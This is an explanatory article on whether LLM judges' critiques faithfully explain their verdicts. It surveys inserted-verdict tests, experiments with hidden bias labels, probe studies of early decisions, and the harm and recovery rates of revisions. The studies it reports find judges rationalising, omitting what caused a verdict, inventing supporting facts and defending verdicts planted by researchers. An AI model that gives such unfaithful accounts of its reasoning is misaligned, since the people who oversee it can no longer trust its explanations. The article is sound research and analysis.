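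A better test removes the opening verdict, keeps the start of the critique, and has the judge finish the critique and then decide. Suppose a judge gives 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, and returns to its original verdict on 90 of the 100 items. If those 90 include 74 of the right verdicts (92.5%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%), ranking verdicts by whether they were reproduced would place a right verdict above a wrong one with probability 0.56, counting ties as half. Reproduction is therefore a weak predictor of correctness in this example.

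The figure of 90 also needs a baseline. When the invented judge writes a fresh critique before its verdict, it agrees with the original verdict on 84 items, so keeping the start of the old critique raised agreement by only 6 items. Researchers would also have to delete phrases that reveal the verdict, such as "so the criterion isn't met". Even then, the test would show that the critique can lead the judge to the verdict, but not that it explains how the judge first reached it.

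### Inserting the opposite verdict

A more demanding test is to start the judge's output with the opposite verdict. If the judge returned false on the hospital item, the researcher writes `"criteria_met": true` and lets the judge write the explanation. The auditor then applies the same rules.

The invented judge's critiques support its own verdict on 92 items and the inserted verdict on 88. The researcher chose the inserted verdicts, so they didn't come from the judge's assessment of the response, yet the judge defends them almost as often as its own. On at least 80 items (92 + 88 − 100), its critiques support "true" in one case and "false" in the other. The inserted verdict is wrong on the 80 items that the judge originally got right, so at least 68 critiques (88 + 80 − 100) defend a wrong verdict.

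This is why 92% consistency is little evidence of faithfulness. Critiques support inserted verdicts almost as often, at 88%. If the judge's own verdicts and inserted verdicts were equally common, the probability that a verdict supported by its critique is the judge's own would be 92/(92 + 88), or 51%, compared with 50% before considering the critique.

The critiques that follow the judge's own verdicts could still be faithful, because the judge might report its real reasons when it has some and make them up when it doesn't. If only 15 critiques had supported the inserted verdict, the critiques would clearly depend on the response, but they could still leave out what determined the verdict. For example, a judge might choose "true" because a response is long and then list the response's real merits. Testing for that requires changing the suspected cause, such as the length.

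The two directions are worth reporting separately because "false" is easier to support under the auditor's rules. The invented judge supports an inserted "false" on 57 of 60 items and an inserted "true" on 31 of 40.

No one seems to have published this test within a single output from an LLM judge. In the closest experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) had 15 models compare 200 pairs of assistant replies and explain their choices. In the next turn, Wu told each model that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

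When the first turn contained only a label, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six still almost always noticed. The paper's abstract gives an increase from near zero to over 50%, which is closer to the most extreme result than to the typical one.

Wu's models could look back at their original choice. When a verdict is inserted, the text contains no earlier verdict that contradicts it, so judges may defend the inserted verdict more often than these rates suggest.

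*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) provides related evidence from a task other than judging. The researchers told models to "secretly choose" one of ten options. This created no hidden choice, because every run had the same transcript up to that point and therefore the same model state. Once a model had stated a choice, its explanations followed that choice. But when the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it in the context beforehand, the model gave that reason. An explanation given after an answer can therefore report an earlier reason, at least if that reason is already in the context.

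Where the researcher puts the opposite verdict may matter too. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with its own earlier answer, but that this bias shrank greatly when the researchers said the answer came from another model. A judge may therefore defend a verdict inserted into its own output more strongly than the same verdict in a user's message.

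### Comparing the two orders

The last test runs the same judge on the same items in both orders, verdict first and critique first, and counts how often the verdicts agree. This figure alone can't separate the effect of the order from randomness, because a judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

For one item, let *p* be the probability that the judge returns true when it gives the verdict first, and *q* the probability when it writes the critique first. The chances of agreement are

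$$A_V = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad A_C = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

for two runs in the same order (verdict-first and critique-first respectively), and

$$A_{VC} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

for one run in each. Subtracting the agreement between orders from the average agreement within them leaves

$$\frac{A_V + A_C}{2} - A_{VC} = (p - q)^2$$

The difference is zero when the order doesn't affect the probability of the verdict, however noisy the judge is. Its average over many items is the mean squared change in that probability.

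The invented judge gives different verdicts in the two orders on 16 of the 100 items, but two runs in the same order also differ on 12 items on average. Changing the order therefore adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) in the probability of a given verdict. Each agreement rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points at this sample size, so the gap could be due to chance.

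Zhang and colleagues measured agreement within one format by judging each item five times and comparing all ten pairs of verdicts. If four verdicts are true and one is false, six of the ten pairs match, so agreement is 0.6. They used this score to measure stability, but it could also serve as the baseline when comparing verdict-first with critique-first judging.

At temperature 0, repeated runs may be almost identical, so any difference between orders looks meaningful even if it comes only from the change in wording. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a suitable baseline. Besides running each judge ten times under the same prompt, the researchers ran it ten times with a different string of 64 random characters added to the system prompt.

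*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) shows why the baseline matters. Qwen3.5-397B judged what position a model had taken in each of 300 conversations, using two prompts. The original prompt asked for a verdict inside tags, and the second asked for evidence and a rationale first. Both prompts produced valid verdicts for 299 conversations, and the verdicts matched in 275 of them (92.0%). The researchers attribute the 24 changes to noise on ambiguous conversations, since no one kind of change dominated.

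They may be right, but they don't report how often the judge gives the same verdict when rerun on the same conversation with the same prompt. If that figure were also 92%, the new prompt would have had no detectable effect, whereas if it were 99%, most of the changes would come from the prompt. They also don't say whether the original prompt allowed reasoning before the verdict, so this may not be a comparison of the two orders.

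As with swapping the responses, agreement between the two orders doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

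## Does the later critique explain the verdict or rationalise it?

A critique written after the verdict can explain it or rationalise it, and reading the critique isn't enough to tell which. When researchers attached irrelevant labels to responses, verdict-first judges often changed their verdicts to suit the labels but rarely mentioned the labels in their reasons. Putting the critique first doesn't reliably prevent rationalisation. On easy questions, language models often seem to choose an answer first and then write reasoning that supports it. On harder questions, the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer.

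### Causing a verdict and explaining it

A critique written after the verdict can't have caused it, but it can still describe the cause accurately. Someone who walks out of a restaurant and then says it was too loud may well be giving the real reason. The claim that a judge's critique misreports what caused its verdict therefore needs evidence beyond the order in which the two were written.

An LLM judge has some of what it would need to do the same. When a transformer writes the critique, it can still draw on the prompt and on intermediate results stored from the step that produced the verdict. Suppose a judge returns false on the hospital item because the reply advises staying at home. When the judge writes its explanation, it could use both the reply and those stored results, but it may not.

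A faithful explanation doesn't have to give a good reason. Suppose a judge picks response A because it is longer, and A also happens to have the right dates. There are at least three critiques it could write:

- "A is longer, so it covers more." This is faithful, although length is a poor reason.
- "A gets the dates right." This is true and supports the verdict, but it leaves out what determined it.
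- "A cites two studies", when A cites none. This is both false and unfaithful.

The verdict is right in all three cases. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges of reasoning, makes the same distinction, noting that reasoning can end in the right answer and still rationalise a conclusion the model reached by other means.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a similar three-way classification. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's private reasoning, asked the model why its answer had left out something it normally included, and sorted the replies into disclosure, fabrication and evasion. A critique of any of these kinds could pass a consistency audit.

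One exchange from Wu's work on misattributed choices shows what rationalisation can look like. DeepSeek-V3 chose response B and criticised response A for describing the materials only vaguely. Wu then told it that it had chosen A and asked why. The model praised A for directly addressing the user's request and criticised B as a confusing tangent. It detected the false claim in the other 99 of the pilot's 100 pairs, so the example shows that a judge can defend either response, but not that it usually would.

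### Cues that judges follow but don't mention

To check whether an explanation leaves out a cause of the verdict, researchers need to know at least one cause, and the simplest way is to plant one. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added sentences to the prompt such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels and left both responses unchanged. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0, gave the selected response first and a reason second in their JSON output, so this was verdict-first judging.

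The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table gives how often each judge chose the first response, before and after the label named first in the row moved from the first response to the second:

| Labels | Dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | ELI5 | 72% → 42% | 58% → 42% |
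| New or old | LitBench | 77% → 61% | 77% → 73% |
| Human or LLM | ELI5 | 45% → 41% | 56% → 50% |
| Human or LLM | LitBench | 78% → 62% | 83% → 61% |
| Expert or unknown | ELI5 | 62% → 44% | Not reported |

Not one explanation mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

A drop from 72% to 42% means that GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Those verdicts depended on the date label, so the explanations left out one of their causes. The explanations may still have reported some of the real causes. When two answers are about equally good, a judge's verdict can depend on their merits and still be changed by a label. The smaller shifts are weaker evidence, since a gap of 4 points is a net change of only four pairs.

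Another problem is that the prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better" and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A date isn't a reason why an answer is better, so a judge that followed the instructions would leave it out even if it could have reported the date's influence. The experiment shows that a developer who read these explanations wouldn't have found the bias, but it is weaker evidence about what the judges would have said if asked what had influenced them.

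Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of label, using the same output template. The title is too strong. Explanations mentioned the labels rarely in most conditions, but in one condition they did so 76% of the time. These are some of the more revealing results:

| Judge | Dataset | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
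|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Verdict-first judges can mention a label that influenced their verdicts. Qwen3-235B did so for the date label on ELI5 in more than half of its explanations. But it also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations, even though swapping that label hardly changed its overall preferences. Individual verdicts may still have depended on ethnicity, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced the verdict.

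*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the same problem for reasoning in general. A model may repeat a hint only to reject it, or repeat it and then solve the task independently. The researchers therefore had an LLM look for reasoning that explicitly said the hint had influenced the answer. The accuracy of this check depends on which LLM does it. Against human labels, 36% of the cases that gpt-oss-20b flagged were correct, compared with 80% for a checker based on GPT-4o.

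Some biases do appear in judges' stated reasons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, while other biases stayed hidden. This may be because citations sound like a respectable reason to prefer an answer. The label experiments partly fit this explanation, since Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B mentioned education most often on ELI5. But they also mentioned ethnicity fairly often, which is not a respectable reason.

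The label experiments show that critiques written after the verdict can omit causes of that verdict. Both experiments used only verdict-first prompts, so they can't show whether critiques written before it would omit fewer.

### Labels on equivalent summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three ways of eliciting a judgement from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. Each model compared two summaries of a document and picked one or declared a tie.

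The researchers begin with a formal definition. If *r* is the judge's ranking, *X* the evidence in the texts and *e* the explanation, they call the explanation faithful when

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

The equation means that once the texts are known, reading the explanation shouldn't change the probability of each verdict. This doesn't capture faithfulness. Given the same two summaries, a judge might sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, and always explain its choice accurately. Its explanation would reveal which one it picked, so the equation would fail even though every explanation was faithful.

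Tapwal and colleagues test cue invariance, which means that the verdict and the measurable properties of the explanation stay the same when irrelevant labels change. This is a sensible test of robustness, and they call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. However, it doesn't measure whether an explanation is honest. If a label swayed a judge and the judge said so, its explanation would change with the label, and the judge would do worse on the test.

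They built a set of 1,000 summaries from documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** each summary has its correct label, which says whether an LLM or a traditional extraction program produced it.
- **Flip:** the two labels swap places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
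- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the true labels and decides again.

Three of the judges preferred the LLM's summary to the traditional one every time, so real differences in quality would have hidden the effect of the labels. Most of the experiments therefore used two paraphrases by the same LLM, with one labelled as traditional, which meant that even the "true" labels weren't strictly true for these pairs. Two people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs. One marked 94 as ties and the other marked 92.

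### Measuring how the explanation changes

Two of the measures concern only the explanation. They use only pairs where the judge gave the same verdict with flipped labels as it did blind, so a change in verdict can't account for any change in the explanation's wording.

Explanation drift measures how far the text moves. Software turns each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the two:

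$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Identical explanations therefore score 0, and two explanations with a cosine of 0.8 score 0.1.

Tapwal and colleagues report average drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 and take this as evidence of substantial rewriting. But a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors for the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange when both explain why the same summary won. Tapwal and colleagues may have calculated the published figures with a different formula. They also give no baseline for harmless rewording, which any change to a prompt could cause.

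Label alignment measures whether an explanation sounds like the label. An explanation scores 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the label that the condition favours, 0 if it is closer to the opposite description, and 0.5 if neither is closer. Mistral had the highest average, at about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35. The other three models averaged 0.10 or below.

These scores don't clearly show rationalisation. Even Mistral's explanations were, on average, slightly closer to the opposite label. A score of 0.43 could still be high if blind explanations scored 0.2, but Tapwal and colleagues don't report the blind score. The placebo badges produced similar alignment in the two most affected judges, so the measure may reflect those judges' usual style as well as the effect of the labels.

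### Locking the evidence first

The experiment compared three prompts. In the baseline, the judge had to give a verdict and a short explanation. In criterion-guided reasoning, it had to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In Proof-Before-Preference, it had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

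After Tapwal and colleagues revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts this often:

| Judge | Baseline | Criterion-guided | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Much of the gap could come from ties, so the support for writing the evidence first may be weaker than it looks. With locked evidence, the judges called 82% to 94% of the blind pairs a tie, while the baseline judges never called one. A judge that rates two summaries as equal has little reason to change its verdict when told who wrote them. Under the flipped labels, Llama with locked evidence called 917 of 1,000 pairs a tie and picked a winner in the other 83. Its revision rate of 5% is about 50 pairs. If all of these were among the 83, it changed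 about 60% of the verdicts in which it picked a winner.

Locking the evidence seemed to keep the labels from influencing the judges. With criterion-guided reasoning, Mistral rated 710 of 1,000 pairs as ties when it judged blind, but only 76 when it was shown the true labels. With locked evidence, the count barely changed, from 824 to 825. These ties were probably right, since people also considered most of the pairs equal.

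The revisions under the baseline are harder to explain. Mistral and Zephyr both picked summary 1 on all 1,000 pairs, under the true labels and under the flipped ones. A judge that followed the labels should have switched when they were flipped. Yet when the researchers revealed the true labels after a first verdict, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr 82%. If these figures cover the same pairs, most of the revisions moved away from the verdict that the true labels had produced on their own. The judges may have changed their verdicts because they were asked twice, but the experiment has no condition that repeats the request without changing the labels. The paper is also inconsistent about which summary the flipped labels favour, so the direction of the label effects is unclear.

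The results provide little evidence about the effect of order alone. Tapwal and colleagues describe criterion-guided reasoning as notes and scores that come before the verdict, but their printed template puts a "verdict" field before an "explanation" field. If the judges followed the template, both the baseline and the criterion-guided judges gave their verdicts first, so their similar revision rates aren't surprising. If the criterion-guided judges wrote their notes first anyway, it made almost no difference, with average revision rates of 79.6% against 80.8%. Besides changing the order, Proof-Before-Preference added separate turns, quotations, numerical scores and a ban on new evidence, and the ban alone could reduce revisions.

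Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and no variation between seeds. Sampling error across items can't explain a 60-point gap, because the standard error for a rate near 80% on 1,000 pairs is only about 1.3 points. The more serious uncertainty is whether other wordings of the three prompts would produce the same ranking.

### Verdicts that settle before the justification

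A masked diffusion model, like the one Yao tested, doesn't have to write text in order, so it can fill in the verdict early even if it belongs at the end.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used this property to study fact verification, which is close to judging. The model receives a claim with evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. Devasier tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, and two ordinary models on 500 real-world claims, with prompts that asked for the verdict and the justification in either order:

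| Model | Verdict-first | Justification-first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The order made little difference to any of them. A 2.8-point gap is about 14 claims, and each figure comes from a single run. Qwen3-8B could also reason before answering in either format.

LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first. When the justification came first, the finished text looked like reasoning followed by a conclusion, and a reader could not tell from the output alone that the model had filled in the conclusion early in generation.

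Devasier then made the model write a set share of the justification before it could fill in the verdict. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay and 86.6% with a 25% delay, when the model had written little more than the JSON structure. It fell to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often had the right verdict early on and abandoned it as the justification grew, which Devasier calls "refinement drift".

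The drift depends on mistakes in the justification. In one case, the model was checking the true claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. In its justification, the model wrote that the real date was September 26, and with that text in place it rejected the claim.

In another test, Devasier fixed a wrong verdict in the output and let LLaDA write the justification around it. This is similar to the inserted-verdict test in the previous section, but with claims instead of responses. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one. Devasier counts the other 56% as rationalisation: 37% had faulty logic, 13% had invented facts, and the LLM classifier labelled 6% "other". The clear cases of rationalisation are therefore about half of all cases.

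Devasier also reversed the test, hiding the verdict and any words that revealed it, and having LLaDA predict the verdict from a given justification. Accuracy was 57.3% with justifications written for wrong verdicts and 97.1% with ones written by people. A justification written after an early decision may therefore support that decision, but the same kind of text can change the verdict if the model has to wait for it before deciding.

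This fits the earlier argument that putting the verdict first protects it from mistakes in the critique, but the result may not apply to ordinary LLM judges. LLaDA had about 48 tokens for its justification, the evidence was already in the prompt, and forcing the model to delay its verdict may have disrupted its usual way of generating text. Tasks that need several steps of deduction could give the opposite result.

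### Where the verdict forms inside a judge

A judge also does a lot of computation in the single step that produces the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied this step in open-weight models. They replaced some of a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for later layers to use, with activations from a different input and checked whether the verdict changed.

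Across 41 judges, these edits first changed the verdict reliably at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. The researchers could read the verdict directly from the activations only later, at about 91%. The edits worked at an earlier layer than the direct reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at 90% to 100% of the way through.

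These percentages describe depth within one step, not position in the written text. They don't show that a judge decides 58% of the way through its critique, or that a critique-first judge decides before it starts writing. The depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten points in each model, using a small sample of items.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about information inside a judge: that it can be decoded from the activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. They show the first two and explicitly leave the third open.

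The difference matters for one of their main results. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. But a classifier can find information that a judge never used, so this result doesn't show that the judges identified the right answer and then wrote dishonest explanations for the wrong one.

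The same methods could help test critiques, because they can identify some causes of a verdict. Disabling a few of the model's attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. If a verdict changed when researchers disabled those heads, a faithful critique would have to mention that position influenced the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied the verdicts and didn't run this test on critiques.

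### Does writing the critique first avoid rationalisation?

Two studies from 2023 gave reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning explains its answer, even when the reasoning comes first. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' step-by-step reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning and found cases where larger models ignored it when giving the final answer.

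More recent work has looked for the answer inside the model before the reasoning begins. For *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of five small instruction-tuned models just before they started to reason. The probes predicted which of two answers each model would eventually give. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

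| Task | Probe score, range over five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The probes were most accurate on tasks where reasoning helped least. On anachronisms, the model's answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began, whereas on logical deduction the reasoning determined more of the answer.

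The probes can't have reached their highest scores just by detecting the correct answer, even though the model usually gives it. With reasoning, Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.8% of the anachronism questions, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have missed most of the model's errors. The actual probe scored 0.999, so it must have predicted many of the wrong answers too.

The researchers also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. This often changed the final answer, and the reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported the new one. In one example, a model had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but after the intervention its reasoning described him as a basketball player. In other cases, the facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

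As with LLaDA, the models often didn't need the reasoning, but bad reasoning could still change an early answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms.

Larger reasoning models show a similar dependence on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier recall questions, a probe could decode the final answer from the model's activations long before it was apparent in the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to be reasoning genuinely. Backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal belief also shifted a lot, so they weren't just for show. Stopping the reasoning once the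 probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions but only 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports early decisions in a different setting, where reasoning models choose whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model produced any reasoning tokens. Steering the activations changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

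None of these models was acting as a judge, but many judging tasks resemble the easier questions. Deciding whether a reply tells someone to go to hospital, for example, takes about as much work as spotting an anachronism. A critique-first judge could easily settle on "false" while reading the reply and then write a critique to match. The critique is more likely to affect the verdict when the criterion requires checking a long calculation.

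Critique-first judges can also write down good evidence and then ignore it. In the evidence-listing test from *Cherry-pick Override*, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side on 27 claims, and on 18 of them it had listed evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same in 23 of its 33 wrong picks. These lists showed a reader the mistake but didn't explain the verdict.

A critique written before the verdict can therefore influence it, but it may not, and it may omit other things that did. Writing the critique first probably reduces rationalisation on items that the judge can't decide at a glance, and has much less effect on the rest. Researchers could test this directly in the label experiments by running the same judge on the same pairs in both orders, then comparing how often the critiques in each order mention a label that changed the verdict.

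## Can a critique make the judge change its verdict?

A verdict-first judge writes its critique after giving its verdict, so the critique can only affect a later verdict, such as one at the end of the output or in a second call. When researchers ask judges to reconsider, the new verdicts can introduce as many errors as they correct. The clearest gains from a second look come when the judge takes it before giving any verdict.

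### Ways to get a second verdict

The simplest design has the judge restate its verdict at the end of the output. Some of the judges in the first-token experiment did this unprompted when they contradicted their opening letter, on 0 to 5.5% of pairs. In the other designs, software makes a second call and the researcher chooses what the judge can see:

| Design | First verdict visible? | First critique visible? |
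|---|---|---|
| Restate at the end of the output | Yes | Yes |
| Judge again with both | Yes | Yes |
| Judge again with only the critique | No | Yes |
| Judge again with only the verdict | Yes | No |
| Judge afresh | No | No |

Having the judge start again without the critique or its first verdict shows how often the verdict changes on its own. The difference between this design and the critique-only design is the effect of reading the critique, and the difference between the critique-only design and the one that shows both is the effect of seeing the first verdict. The first two designs in the table contain the same judgement, so any difference between them comes from the new request. The wording of that request matters, because "correct any errors" suggests that there are some.

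Suppose the second verdict differs from the first on 10 of 100 items when the judge sees neither its first verdict nor its critique, on 6 when it sees only the critique, and on 2 when it sees both. Reading the critique prevented four changes and seeing the verdict prevented four more, so this judge's critiques mostly reinforce its first verdict. A critique written before any verdict might be more useful, because one written afterwards tends to support the verdict it follows. No published study appears to have run all five designs on the same judge and items.

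Taking a majority vote over several fresh judgments may not help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The paper attributes the small gain to correlated errors. But this judge was right less than half the time, so voting would probably not have helped even with independent errors.

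### When corrections and new errors cancel out

A second verdict can repair a mistake or spoil a right verdict, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of models revising their own answers, counts them separately. If *R* wrong answers become right and *D* right answers become wrong, accuracy over *N* items changes by

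$$\Delta = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after revision, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

Here is an invented judge that gives 1,000 true-or-false verdicts and then reconsiders them:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 750 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 |

The judge changed 100 verdicts, or 10%, but its accuracy stayed at 80%. It corrected 50 of its 200 wrong verdicts, a recovery rate of 25%, and reversed 50 of its 800 right ones, a harm rate of 6.25%. These changes cancelled out because wrong verdicts were four times as likely to change as right ones but only a quarter as common.

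More generally, if *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate, reconsidering raises accuracy only when

$$a < \frac{r}{r + h}$$

A judge that is already good therefore needs a very low harm rate to gain anything.

The second look in this example still has some value. Changing 100 verdicts at random would correct about 20 and make about 80 wrong, which would lower accuracy to 74%. The changes also help identify unreliable verdicts, because the judge's first verdict was right on only half of the items where it changed its verdict, compared with 83% of the others. A developer could send those 100 items to a person instead of accepting the new verdicts.

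*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard question-answering tasks. With one correction method, the model repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, the method would raise accuracy for a model that starts below about 84% and lower it for one that starts above. (The rates would probably change with the difficulty of the questions, so this is only a rough guide.)

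Recent models differ a lot in how many errors they correct and how many they introduce when they review their choices. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models decided whether to keep recommendations that came from a flawed simulator, then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15, a net gain of two.

### Does the first verdict anchor the second?

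An earlier verdict can pull the next one towards it even when no critique comes with it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They used three versions of the prompt:

- The baseline contained the task, the text and the rubric.
- The second version added that the text was a revision.
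- The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4.

The text was the same in all three prompts, so the prior score contained no information about it. A judge that ignored the score would have given the same average each time.

The researchers made 192,000 calls and obtained 185,271 usable scores. The prompt asked for JSON with the score listed before the rationale, so these were verdict-first judgements (DeepSeek-R1 could also reason beforehand). The table compares the third version with the baseline:

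| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

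Cohen's *d* divides the change in score by the typical spread of the scores, so −0.71 is a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations. The 95% intervals for the change in score lie below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Some are wide, such as Claude's, which runs from −1.14 to −0.25, because there were only 20 texts, despite thousands of calls.

The judges may not have been responding to the number itself. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the fall was about the same for prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9. The judge may have taken any failing score as a sign that someone had rejected the text. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt number, or show whether a high prior score would raise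 the next one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labelled messages from a compliance system, each in one of three categories. A Llama 3 8B classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those when it judged them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers put a made-up wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 switched to the made-up label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one.

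These results also include a case where corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Judging afresh, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's errors but got wrong 52 answers the classifier had right, so accuracy over all 441 messages went from 49.7% to 48.8%. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis before the decision, GPT-4.1 corrected 82 errors and introduced 70, and accuracy rose to 52.4%.

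That request didn't stop the earlier verdict from influencing GPT-4.1. With the made-up labels, it changed 20 of 149 right answers to match them, and on the summary the drop in score grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. But GPT-4.1 wrote only about 50 more tokens on the summary, and the required JSON still listed the score first, so some of the analysis may have come too late to affect the score. A warning to ignore the metadata kept accuracy stable on the messages but didn't reduce the drop on the summary.

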